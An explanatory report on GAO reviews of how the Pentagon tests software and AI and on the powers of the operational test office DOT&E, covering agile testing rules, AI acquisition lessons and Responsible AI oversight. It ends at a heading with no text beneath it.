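# GAO reviews of Pentagon software and AI testing, and what they mean for the operational test office

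## What do GAO and DOT&E do, and why are software and AI hard to test?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examining how they spend public money and whether their programs work. Since 2023 GAO has published several reviews of how the Department of Defense (DOD), which some of its own documents now call the Department of War, develops software, buys artificial intelligence and tests weapons. Those reviews are relevant to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an abbreviation used for both a Pentagon official and the small office that official runs. The office judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The Secretary of Defense cut its staff in 2025.

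### How a GAO review works

GAO (2014) lists three ways for a review to begin: a member or committee of Congress asks for it, a mandate requires it, or the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, starts it on his own authority. Under its protocols for dealing with Congress, GAO gives mandates first priority. A mandate can be a law or a provision in the report that a committee publishes with a bill. Most of the reviews discussed here began with a committee report provision.

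The review of testing policy, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), is a fair example of the method. A House committee requested it in a report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2023, and GAO did the work from August 2023 to December 2025. The auditors compared DOD's written test policies with GAO's "leading practices", which are drawn from successful companies. They chose policies over guidance because policies are binding, while guidance is mostly optional. They also interviewed officials, visited three test organizations and reviewed documents from eight weapon programs. GAO calls that sample nongeneralizable, meaning that the eight programs illustrate problems but cannot show how common the problems are. DOD received a draft in June 2025 and sent written comments in November. GAO printed the comments with its replies.

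GAO has broad rights of access to agency information, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. A recommendation names an official and an action, typically in the form "the Secretary of Defense should ensure that...", and the agency answers in one of three ways:

- **Concurred:** the agency agrees. This can mean less than it seems to, because an agency may concur and add that its existing rules already do the job.
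- **Partially concurred:** the agency accepts some of the recommendation, or accepts the aim and disputes the means.
- **Did not concur:** the agency refuses. GAO may keep the recommendation anyway.

A recommendation stays open until GAO marks it "closed-implemented" or "closed-not implemented", whether or not the agency agrees with it. An agency can therefore agree and leave the recommendation open for years, and a closed recommendation may be one that nobody carried out. According to GAO's *Recommendations* page, agencies implement about 75% of recommendations within four years. GAO follows up with agencies and posts the status online. Stronger action has to come from Congress, which can write a recommendation into law or attach conditions to funding.

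### What DOT&E can and cannot do

Congress created the office in September 1983, according to the source credit in Justia's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1996). The Senate had backed the idea by 91 votes to 5. In an August 2026 letter protesting the 2025 cuts, members of the armed services committees recalled that Congress acted because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). That history explains why Congress wanted weapons judged by someone who did not answer to the people buying them.

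Section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines the Director's job. The President appoints a civilian, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director and staff are independent of DOD's acquisition officials, and the Director may give views directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The earlier wording was slightly stronger. According to the amendment history in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an online copy of the statute, the Director once reported to the Secretary "personally", with no intervening review. Congress struck that sentence in 1993 and added the present right of direct access in 1994.

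The Director also reports to Congress. By January 31 each year, the Director must send a report on the past fiscal year's operational and live-fire testing to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. If the report is classified or otherwise restricted, the Director must include an unrestricted version for Congress. The Director must answer requests for information from any congressional committee.

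Inside DOD, the Director sets policy for operational testing, monitors all of it, can send observers to tests, and has access to any records or data the work requires. In December 2025 Congress amended the statute to require that operational testing support the objectives of the acquisition system and that the Secretary request enough money for the office to do its duties. The amended statute also lets the Director hire federally funded research centers to help with oversight.

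The powers with the most bite are in section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, and they follow the life of a major weapon program:

1. Before operational testing starts, the Director must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding.
2. After the testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat.
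3. DOD may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until the congressional defense committees have that report. They must receive the same text that the Secretary received.

Production has to wait for the Director's report, but section 4171 does not require the report to be favorable, so the Director has no veto over the weapon. DOD can even put a system into use early, in which case the Director must submit the report as soon as practicable. The Director has more power at the first step, because a major weapon program cannot hold its operational test without an approved plan, and it cannot move to full-rate production without that test.

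### Who runs the tests

DOT&E runs no tests of its own. The work divides as follows:

| Kind of testing | Purpose | Who runs it | Who oversees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental | Find faults and improve the design before initial production or deployment | Contractors and government testers | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
| Operational | Judge effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment | Test organizations of the military departments | DOT&E |
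| Live-fire | Measure how well a system protects its users, or how lethal a munition is | Government testers | DOT&E |

In live-fire testing, crews shoot at a vehicle or aircraft loaded with its fuel and explosives, using munitions an enemy would probably use, or they fire a new missile at realistic targets. Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires this testing early enough to correct the design. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

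The law separates developmental testing from operational testing. Congress bars the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. It also bars employees of a major weapon's contractor from taking part in the operational test, unless DOD plans for them to support the system in combat. DOD policy encourages "integrated testing", in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data. This is meant to reveal faults sooner and allow a smaller final operational test, but it does not replace that test.

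### The four pathways and the oversight list

Since January 2020 DOD has let programs choose among six acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews and documents. Four matter for weapons:

- **Major capability acquisition** is the traditional route for large systems. Its costliest programs are the major defense acquisition programs. In June 2025 GAO counted 79 of them, with planned investment of about $2.3 trillion.
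- **Middle tier of acquisition** is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and skips many of the traditional steps. GAO counted 20 such programs in the same assessment, worth about $44.5 billion.
- **Urgent capability acquisition** is for needs that troops have now and that cannot wait for a normal program.
- **Software acquisition** is for software that developers deliver in short cycles. Each program needs a user agreement, a written commitment on how users will take part throughout development.

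A program's acquisition pathway affects how much DOT&E sees. The office keeps an oversight list of the programs whose testing it monitors. Under DOD policy, its responsibilities include approving the operational testing in programs' test plans and judging whether programs carried it out adequately. Its statutory duties cover major defense acquisition programs. The middle tier is outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but some middle-tier and classified programs are on the list.

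Part of the explanation is that section 139 lets the Director designate a program as "major" for the purposes of that section. Section 4171 uses the same definition for plan approval and reporting, so a designation brings those powers with it. But the designation is optional, and a Director who is short of staff or under pressure can decline to make it. Outsiders can't easily see how DOD makes such choices. The August 2026 letter asked the Secretary for the criteria for adding or removing programs, how often the review happens and who decides, which suggests that even members of the armed services committees did not have the answers.

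### Why one test at the end fits an aircraft better than software

DOD's traditional approach is linear. Testing begins once engineers have settled the requirements and enough of the design. A factory then builds a small batch, which operational testers try out before full production. This suits aircraft because the hundredth airframe off the line is much like the ones the testers flew, so their findings stay useful for years. Changing a wing after production has started is also slow and expensive, so a firm checkpoint beforehand makes sense.

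Software is hard to test because it changes so often that the version in use may no longer be the version tested. In agile development, teams work in short cycles, testing the result of each and showing it to users. They aim first for a minimum viable product, a version with just enough capability to be worth fielding, and then improve it. Suppose a program releases a new version every four weeks, and the operational test and its report together take six months. When the report comes out, users will be about six versions past the one tested. The legal checkpoint is also hard to apply to software, because copying software costs almost nothing and there is no obvious moment when low-rate production ends and full-rate production begins.

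DOD also cannot solve this by sending software down one pathway and hardware down another, because modern weapons are networks of hardware and software, which GAO calls cyber-physical. For example, an aircraft on the traditional pathway may have a stable airframe and mission software that changes constantly.

Machine learning adds a different problem because a model's behavior depends on its training data as well as its code. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts it with traditional software, which follows fixed instructions and gives the same result each time. A machine-learning model gets general parameters and learns the task from examples. To teach one to spot submarines in a video feed, developers show it labeled images of submarines, ideally from many angles, and staff check which ones it identifies correctly. A tester can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to an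 instruction, but a model's fault may come from images missing from its training data.

An AI system's behavior can also change after fielding. Developers may retrain the model on new data, making it somewhat different from the system that passed the test. Or the model may stay the same while conditions change, such as when the enemy launches a new class of submarine or the navy fits a different camera. A pass describes performance only under the test conditions, so someone has to keep monitoring the system afterwards.

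A DOD acquisition official told GAO that the software pathway is the preferred one for AI. That pathway favors releasing a first version quickly, but officials at the Joint AI Center, which DOD later folded into the office of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), and at the Defense Digital Service warned against rushing to a minimum viable product for AI that supports combat. Gathering data, training and testing for operational usefulness may take longer than an ordinary agile project allows.

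Simulation lets testers run far more trials than they could on a range, including in weather the range does not have that day. But for major weapon programs, under section 4171, an assessment based exclusively on modeling or simulation does not count as the required operational test.

Congress has started to loosen the sequence for new programs. Section 218 of the defense act of December 18, 2025, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, requires an alternative test pathway. It covers programs "relating to software and covered hardware" that begin on or after that date, and any others the Secretary designates. These programs need no traditional test master plan or initial operational test. Instead, the military departments must write a single strategy for developmental and operational testing and collect raw data continuously.

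For the programs it oversees on this pathway, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to the data and judges, among other things, whether a program learns from its tests fast enough. In exchange, it loses the power to approve tests in advance, which is its strongest power under section 4171. This is a large change in the office's role. The new approach suits software much better than a single final test does, but it relies on the office having enough people who can read the data as it arrives.

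### The main reviews, by date

- **June 29, 2023, GAO-23-105850**, *Artificial Intelligence*: how DOD guides its buyers of AI, compared with the factors that 13 companies reported considering.
- **July 20, 2023, GAO-23-105867**, *Defense Software Acquisitions*: requirements, oversight and tools for weapon programs that develop software with agile methods.
- **July 27, 2023, GAO-23-106222**, *Leading Practices*: how leading companies develop complex products in iterative cycles, the source of the yardstick in the testing review.
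- **December 11, 2025, GAO-26-107009**, *Weapon Systems Testing*: DOD's plans to modernize testing, and its test policies measured against that yardstick.
- **June 30, 2026, GAO-26-108859**, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026): the 2025 reorganization of DOT&E and its effect on oversight.

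## Do the Pentagon's rules let testers keep pace with agile software?

DOD's rules best help testers keep pace with software when a program uses the software acquisition pathway, but very few weapon programs do. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 51 programs reported using agile or similar methods. Only three of them used the software pathway, up from none a year earlier, and the other 48 followed the rules of other pathways. In a March 2025 memorandum, the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that DOD had struggled to move away from a buying process centered on hardware.

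### The 2023 review of agile development

Congress mandated GAO's July 2023 review, *Defense Software Acquisitions*, which examined whether DOD's rules for setting requirements and for overseeing programs suit agile work, and whether programs have modern engineering tools. The auditors read policies and guidance, interviewed officials and user representatives, and looked at five weapon programs, chosen partly for their use of agile. Five programs can't represent all the others, so the findings about policy carry more weight than those about practice.

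According to GAO, agile should get working software to users in less than a year. The older "waterfall" approach can take more than ten.

On the software pathway, a program writes a short capability needs statement and signs a user agreement. Officials then track its progress with metrics and assessments of whether the results justify further investment. GAO found that DOD generally had no equivalent rules for weapon programs doing agile work on other pathways. A team writing an aircraft's software could show users a new version every month while its formal requirements went unchanged for years. DOD also had no plan for getting engineering tools to all programs and had not identified the resources to do so.

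GAO made one recommendation for each gap. DOD partially agreed with all three, and all three were still open in October 2026.

In its recommendation on requirements, GAO asked DOD to extend the needs statement and the user agreement to every program that uses agile. DOD offered only to clarify that software embedded in a larger system can use both documents without revalidating requirements that DOD has already approved. It planned that change for December 2024 and updates to its oversight rules for March 2025. Revised versions of two acquisition instructions now include agile practices, but they were only due to enter formal coordination by the end of September 2026.

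DOD has come closest to doing what GAO recommended on tools. It approved a plan in September 2024, but the plan leaves the military departments to find the money, whereas GAO wants DOD to identify resources across the whole department. Officials have reported no further action since 2025. GAO lists drafts and memos on its web page, but it reported in its July 2026 assessment that DOD had not yet acted on the recommendations about requirements and oversight.

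The March 2025 memorandum made the software pathway the preferred one for the software components of weapon programs. DOD could therefore also move an aircraft's software to that pathway, which has agile rules, instead of rewriting the aircraft's rules. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program partly does this by developing additional capabilities on the software pathway while vendors write the embedded software under the middle tier.

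### What GAO measured the test rules against

The December 2025 review covered the testers' side of the problem. By then, the major programs in GAO's annual count expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019.

GAO's yardstick came from 14 companies, which it had chosen for their rankings and awards, their record of innovation and their finances. From their methods GAO derived four practices for testing:

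- Bring testers in early enough to help write the acquisition strategy, the program manager's overall plan, so that they can ask for the data and models they will need.
- Test in repeated cycles that combine developmental and operational testing and lead to a minimum viable product.
- Give testers the contractor's digital twin, a virtual copy of the system that is updated with live data, and its digital thread, the shared data source that links everyone working on the system.
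- Write user agreements into test plans, so that users comment throughout testing.

DOD's own planners already wanted much of this. DOT&E's April 2023 Strategy Implementation Plan has five goals, including faster delivery of weapons that work and better testing of systems "built to change over time". It also calls for more use of credible digital twins. A May 2024 report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives DOD independent advice, found that digital engineering can improve cost and schedule, but that DOD lacks common standards and some programs can't afford the tools. The board's August 2024 report urged a shift to continuous development and testing.

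A DOT&E official told GAO that the office had no formal response to the May report and was already carrying out the Board's recommendations through its 2023 plan. GAO examined the binding rules instead of checking progress on the plans, because the plans varied too much in detail.

### One application and one aircraft

The two most important instructions here are Instruction 5000.89, from November 2020, which governs developmental testing, and Instruction 5000.98, DOD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took over operational and live-fire testing in December 2024.

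Suppose a contractor writes two pieces of software for DOD, both in monthly cycles. One is a mission-planning application on the software pathway. The other is the mission software inside a new aircraft on the major capability pathway. By GAO's reading, the rules differ as follows:

| Rule | Planning application | Aircraft software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental testers help with the acquisition strategy (5000.89) | Yes | No |
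| Operational testers help with the acquisition strategy (5000.98) | Yes | Yes |
| Test strategies or plans must cover iterative testing (both) | Yes | No, though 5000.89 requires iterative cybersecurity testing |
| Developmental testers must consider digital twins (5000.89) | For some programs | No |
| The program needs a user agreement (separate acquisition policy) | Yes | No |

Neither instruction guarantees testers access to digital twins or digital threads on any acquisition pathway. Both mention user feedback during testing only for urgent capability programs, so even the planning application's user agreement comes from acquisition policy rather than from either instruction.

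Under Instruction 5000.98, the application must reach users within a year of DOD committing the money, and new capabilities must follow at least annually. Operational testers are supposed to work inside the developer's pipeline, the chain of tools that builds, tests and releases each version. For every increment, including those that won't be deployed, they observe the tests, decide which data they can use and note what is missing for next time. A release may need a full initial operational test or only an operational assessment, depending on how critical it is. The test organization chooses between them, and DOT&E approves the choice if the program is on the oversight list.

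The aircraft's testing follows acquisition milestones. Testers update the master plan for each decision and report before the program moves on. If two milestones are three years apart, the software goes through about 36 monthly versions between them. The instruction encourages integrated testing on every pathway, so testers can work between milestones, but the section on major capability programs does not tie their work to software releases.

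A middle tier program is in much the same position as the aircraft. Instruction 5000.89 does give its developmental testers a part in the acquisition strategy, but neither instruction requires its test plans to be iterative. GAO's main finding was that the practices appear mostly in the rules for software and urgent programs, while major capability and middle tier programs receive most of the money.

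### DOT&E's own manual on software

The Pentagon's rules cover the aircraft software somewhat more than the two instructions suggest. Instruction 5000.98 came with five manuals, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. One of them, DOD Manual 5000.96, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), covers software embedded in any system on any pathway.

The manual requires software testing to keep pace with software releases. The program manager must set out users' involvement in a user agreement, give operational testers access to the contractor's data, test tools and pipelines, and budget for all this. The testers use results from the developer's cycle where those are good enough and otherwise run independent tests. They should streamline their reports so that findings arrive in time for a release.

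This manual is not on the list of policies that GAO published with its review, although much of the manual consists of things that program managers and testers "must" do. According to GAO, DOD officials argued in May 2025 that the leading practices already existed elsewhere, and pointed to the systems engineering and digital engineering policies. The omission matters most for user agreements, which the manual requires for embedded software but GAO reported missing from test policy.

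Even so, the manual closes only part of the gap. It does not govern developmental testing, where the closest equivalent is a January 2025 guidebook listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, and guidebooks are generally optional. The manual also requires operational testers to embed with developers only "as resources allow", so an understaffed test organization can choose not to embed them without breaking the rule.

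Programs also fall well short of the manual in practice. Of the 48 programs that GAO checked against its leading practices in 2026, 45 collected user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned a user agreement. Some of those programs started years before the manual came out.

### What GAO found in the programs' plans

GAO chose its eight examples only from major defense and middle tier programs, favoring those that officials or documents had identified as possible users of modern design tools or test methods. That should have tilted the sample toward more advanced programs, yet GAO found no evidence that they had applied the leading practices in testing. Officials at nearly half of the programs said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. The sample can't show whether the software pathway's better rules work in practice, because GAO did not consider programs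 on that pathway.

The T-7A, an Air Force trainer, shows why early involvement matters. Its acquisition strategy does not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiating with a contractor for such material has sometimes taken an extra year. Test plans for the F-22 fighter's new sensors, a middle tier program, do not consider how continuing user feedback could inform repeated tests.

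The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft program planned to use digital tools, but not an iterative test approach. By July 2026 it had started developing a digital twin, and GAO counted it among the four of 48 programs that had or planned a full one. A twin doesn't make testing iterative by itself, because engineers can use it to prepare for one big test at the end.

The Navy did not fully implement an iterative test process on the Ford-class aircraft carrier. Navy testers said that many programs put off testing while they deal with other problems, and that the acquisition system gives managers no incentive to involve testers early. Testers also cause delays. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that, historically, they did not usually share findings with a program until the test report was signed. If a program releases software monthly, a finding held that long may concern a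 version that users no longer have.

GAO also gave the military departments' own test policies low marks, partly because it gave no credit for repeating DOD-wide rules that the departments must follow anyway. The Air Force and Army go beyond the DOD-wide rule by asking for developmental testers' involvement in acquisition strategies on every pathway, while the Navy added nothing.

### Thirteen recommendations and DOD's objections

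In 12 of its 13 recommendations, GAO asks DOD's central test officials, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy to each require three things: testers' input into acquisition strategies, iterative testing with digital twins and threads, and user agreements in test plans. The last recommendation is that the acquisition under secretary should also require testers' input into acquisition strategies.

| Who must act | Recommendations | Reply in the 2025 report | Target date, as of March 2026 |
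| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and engineering under secretary, with DOT&E | 1–3 | Partially concurred | End of 2026 |
| Air Force | 4–6 | Concurred | End of 2026 |
| Army | 7–9 | Concurred | End of 2027 |
| Navy: strategies and iterative testing | 10–11 | Partially concurred | End of 2027 |
| Navy: user agreements | 12 | Did not concur | None |
| Acquisition and sustainment under secretary | 13 | Concurred | January 2028 |

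DOD had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations by October 2026, when GAO still listed them all as open. DOD concurred with seven, partially concurred with five and rejected one. GAO's web page swaps the replies to recommendations 1–3 with those to 4–6, but this doesn't change the totals. The Air Force's concurrence means little, because it said its existing policy was enough for two of the three recommendations addressed to it, and GAO had already reviewed that policy and found it inadequate.

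DOD agreed that testers should help shape acquisition strategies, but its main objection was that a test policy lacks the authority to require this of the officials who write them. Recommendation 13 would solve that problem, and GAO urged the acquisition under secretary to move quickly. DOD said it could not carry out recommendation 1 until it had dealt with recommendation 13, yet it promises recommendation 1 by the end of 2026 and recommendation 13 by January 2028. Unless some of the acquisition rules come out early, the test officials will miss their date or publish a rule that DOD itself considers beyond their authority.

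DOD made a similar argument that minimum viable products come from acquisition strategies, not test plans. GAO replied that DOD misunderstood how companies develop and test these products. DOD has a point about who decides what goes into a first version, but testers can still plan around that version once the program has chosen it. DOD agreed to consider requiring iterative test plans.

The Navy refused to require user agreements because its policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators on choosing the tasks, measures and conditions for a test. GAO answered that the policy does not provide a process for getting users' views throughout testing. GAO is right, because a sailor who helps choose test conditions at the start may never see the next version. By March 2026, the Navy planned only to recommend in its test manual that program managers invite fleet representatives onto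 their test teams. DOT&E's manual, which also applies to the Navy, already requires user agreements for embedded software.

DOD and the Navy also complained that GAO had blamed testing for delays. GAO said it had not meant to and clarified the text. Its report compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals problems that began earlier, often with optimistic plans.

GAO gave a weaker answer to DOD's request for an estimate of costs and savings. It agreed that DOD should weigh the costs, but gave no figures and pointed to the benefits that companies get. An Army air defense program told GAO in 2026 that a digital twin needs a large early investment in tools, data systems and skilled staff, and that proprietary data could cause problems later. Testers often have no money of their own for such tools and depend on the programs they test.

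### Do company practices suit an independent tester?

DOT&E has to stay independent of the people buying the weapon, unlike a company testing a product it wants to sell. GAO nonetheless makes the same recommendations for developmental and operational testers, and its review does not fully analyze this difference in independence. An operational tester who comments on every version may eventually have to judge a design they helped shape.

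The evidence from companies is also limited. GAO chose the 14 firms for their success, so studying them can't show whether less successful firms do the same things.

DOD's instruction also calls for operational testing to use a production-representative system, trained operators and realistic threats, conditions that an early prototype may not meet. Boeing flew two of its own T-7A prototypes in fiscal year 2025, and DOT&E monitored the testing to support a report for the upcoming production decision. But DOT&E will not use data from those aircraft in its final evaluation. Earlier access to a contractor's data can therefore reveal problems sooner without shortening the final evaluation.

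Instruction 5000.98 offers a way to combine early involvement with independence. Operational testers must set criteria for accepting data from integrated testing before that testing starts. They must also review data they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. Developers can then supply much of the evidence while independent testers judge it. Reviewing accepted data could become a large job for software that changes every month.

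On this basis, early involvement and repeated testing carry over fairly well. Digital twins are harder because the contractor builds the model, and independent testers need their own reasons to trust it.

### The November 2025 memorandum

In a November 7, 2025 memorandum, the Secretary of Defense ordered DOD to turn its acquisition system into a "warfighting acquisition system" that fields weapons faster. Under the memorandum, DOD must modernize test infrastructure, adopt an adaptable test approach, streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. The memorandum came out months after DOD received GAO's draft, so GAO did not assess whether these changes would fix the problems it had found.

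GAO still used the memorandum in its replies, advising the Navy to treat it as a "launch pad" because it reflects several leading practices. It does reflect them on speed and adaptability, but reducing oversight is not one of GAO's four practices and could work against them, because testing every release takes more of testers' time than testing once at the end.

DOD published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy the same month, with plans to build user feedback into acquisition strategies and tailor test plans to each program's size and type. In June 2026 GAO reported that acquisition policies still did not treat iterative development as a founding principle for all weapon programs.

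## What has GAO found about how the Pentagon buys and checks AI?

GAO has found that DOD lacks department-wide guidance on buying AI and that the office meant to make DOD's AI safe and trustworthy is short-staffed. GAO has made ten recommendations to DOD in four reviews since June 2023. DOD accepted all ten at least in part but has been slow to act on the older ones.

### The 2023 review of AI buying

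When GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* in June 2023, neither DOD nor the military services had issued guidance specific to buying AI. GAO counted policies and procedures such as DOD instructions as guidance, but not informal guidebooks and checklists. DOD's acquisition office had been adapting the software pathway for AI, but that work paused while DOD set up CDAO, and CDAO had no timeline for its own guidance. An Army official told GAO that Army commands could buy AI however they chose, which made it harder to fit AI into the acquisition pathways.

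Some offices had filled the gap with their own materials. The Air Force wrote a guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and CDAO offered contract templates through Tradewind, its marketplace for AI suppliers.

GAO asked 13 companies in defense, banking, healthcare and other sectors what they consider when they acquire AI. It sorted their 31 answers into five groups:

- **Mission need:** whether AI suits the problem and the staff have the skills to use it.
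- **Business case:** whether to build or buy, what it will cost, and whether there is enough clean data.
- **Contracts:** how to secure data rights and avoid depending on one vendor.
- **Testing:** whether a proposed product works and will keep working.
- **Future use:** whether the product can adapt and the organization is ready for it.

Several companies said that buyers should expect some AI projects to fail and should find out which ones before spending much on them. Some companies therefore make vendors demonstrate a proof of concept first. Two companies don't always tell vendors at that stage how they will measure performance, and they have their own experts examine the results.

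One company also advised testing after deployment to catch drift, the loss of reliability when conditions no longer match the training data. Buyers need to budget for retraining and decide what would make them retire the system. Companies disagreed about algorithms that nobody can fully explain. One said they may be unsuitable for sensitive problems, while another would accept limited explanations for some functions, such as human resources, if the technology was proven and protected privacy.

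This advice is sensible for a buyer, but it is based only on the companies' own account of what they do. Three of the 13 companies build their AI in-house and buy none from commercial vendors. Tolerating failure also makes more sense in a cheap trial than in a weapon that troops are about to use.

GAO recommended that CDAO prioritize department-wide guidance, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. DOD agreed with all four recommendations. GAO lists the recommendation to CDAO as partially addressed and the other three as open. CDAO published an AI adoption strategy in November 2023, and by May 2025 it had drafted a decision aid that was still in internal review.

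Three guidance documents are delayed because the services are waiting for a late document from CDAO. The Air Force told GAO in November 2024 that it would write its guidance after CDAO issued an AI strategy, and the Navy said much the same in February 2025. CDAO's adoption strategy had been out for at least a year by then, so the services were apparently waiting for something more specific.

### Who works on AI?

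DOD also can't fully identify its AI workforce. In a December 2023 review, GAO found that DOD had described AI work roles but had not made anyone responsible for coding them into its personnel systems or set a timeline for doing so. Without that information, DOD can't forecast how many AI specialists it needs, including those who can test AI.

GAO recommended that DOD assign the responsibility, set a timeline and make its workforce plans consistent with each other. DOD partially concurred with all three recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to code the work roles by September 2026 and finish the wider work of identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update, and the September 2026 deadline has now passed. GAO lists the recommendation on workforce plans as partially addressed.

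### Thirteen purchases and the trouble with testing them

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Four of the purchases were DOD's: an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, an Army project to build AI infrastructure and test services, and Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses Maven to analyze imagery and identify potential targets for people to assess.

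Officials had trouble testing AI both before and after they awarded contracts. AI services vary so much that officials have no standard test to use before an award. After an award, a model's performance may deteriorate, so officials have to keep testing. Contracts can also limit that testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline for its disaster-planning software, then found that it could not require the vendor to do post-award testing.

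FEMA had a different problem with a model used to detect disaster damage in aerial images. The model was poor at distinguishing types of dwellings, and officials expected more errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, so other FEMA staff using the same contract might not learn of it.

In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor can't access. A vendor who has the test images can train a model on them, and the model will score well without being any better at recognizing new ones. The office also said that test data should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. A model that does well on clear photographs may fail on blurred drone video.

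Maven shows why buyers need to think about testing before they sign a contract. Officials there struggled to decide how many rights to data and intellectual property the government needed in order to keep later competitions open. They met with lawyers and contracting staff for two days but still wanted more training on the subject. Later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership.

DOD also funded Maven at first without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. Testers need a stated requirement to measure a model against, and they may not get the data they need if the government lacks the rights to it. Maven did better on early testing, as its officials gave several vendors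 small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger purchases.

Other programs may not learn about any of this, because DOD's policies do not require officials to record lessons from AI purchases. GAO recommended that the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment require officials to record these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them in a government-wide repository. DOD agreed. This would help new programs copy Maven's better clauses, but it would not require them to do any testing.

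### What ten components said about Responsible AI

GAO's most recent review, published on October 14, 2026, covers Responsible AI, which is DOD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. According to GAO, DOD adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense added six tenets in a May 2021 memo. A 2022 plan, the Pathway, divided the work into 64 tasks. CDAO leads this work, but DOD's components, such as the military services and defense agencies, do much of it.

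The tenets include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

DOD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten components between June and August 2025, asking each about one use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

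| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
| --- | --- |
| Do the system's requirements match the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had done this or begun to |
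| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

The answers about requirements and monitoring are the most worrying. Contractors build to requirements, so a tenet left out of them may never be built into the system. If nobody monitors a deployed model, its users may not learn that it has drifted until it makes a serious mistake.

Six offices had found risks, as a careful office should. The four that had found none may have safe systems, or they may not have looked hard enough. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That might explain some of the "don't know" answers on monitoring.

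Ten cases out of at least 378 can't show how common any of these problems are, and GAO cautioned against generalizing from them. The survey also can't show whether the systems are safe, because respondents were describing their own projects. They had little reason to invent gaps, so the problems they reported are more credible than their assurances. A "yes" on monitoring may mean only that monitoring was planned. The survey does establish that, in mid-2025, some AI projects were under way without requirements that matched DOD's own principles.

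Bot Mutiny reports that some components described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. Better contract terms could reduce this kind of problem.

### The council that stopped meeting

DOD has a Responsible AI Working Council where components can discuss such problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while building their own oversight structure. GAO conducted its survey almost entirely during this gap, so the answers come from a period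 when components were coordinating less than usual.

The council still has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. In the 2022 Pathway, DOD had already told the council to formalize its role through a charter.

A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. As of April 2026, CDAO's records showed that 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks were incomplete.

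GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. DOD agreed to both recommendations by email. A charter should be easy to write, but DOD's agreement on staffing is harder to believe because CDAO officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while DOD restructured the office. A GAO representative told NPR that DOD had carried out neither recommendation by October 22.

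GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Those recommendations, some of which date from 2022, were still open in May 2026. GAO found that DOD has implemented at least one recommendation from the 2022 review by setting up a process to check each year whether its AI strategy needs revising.

### The case for speed

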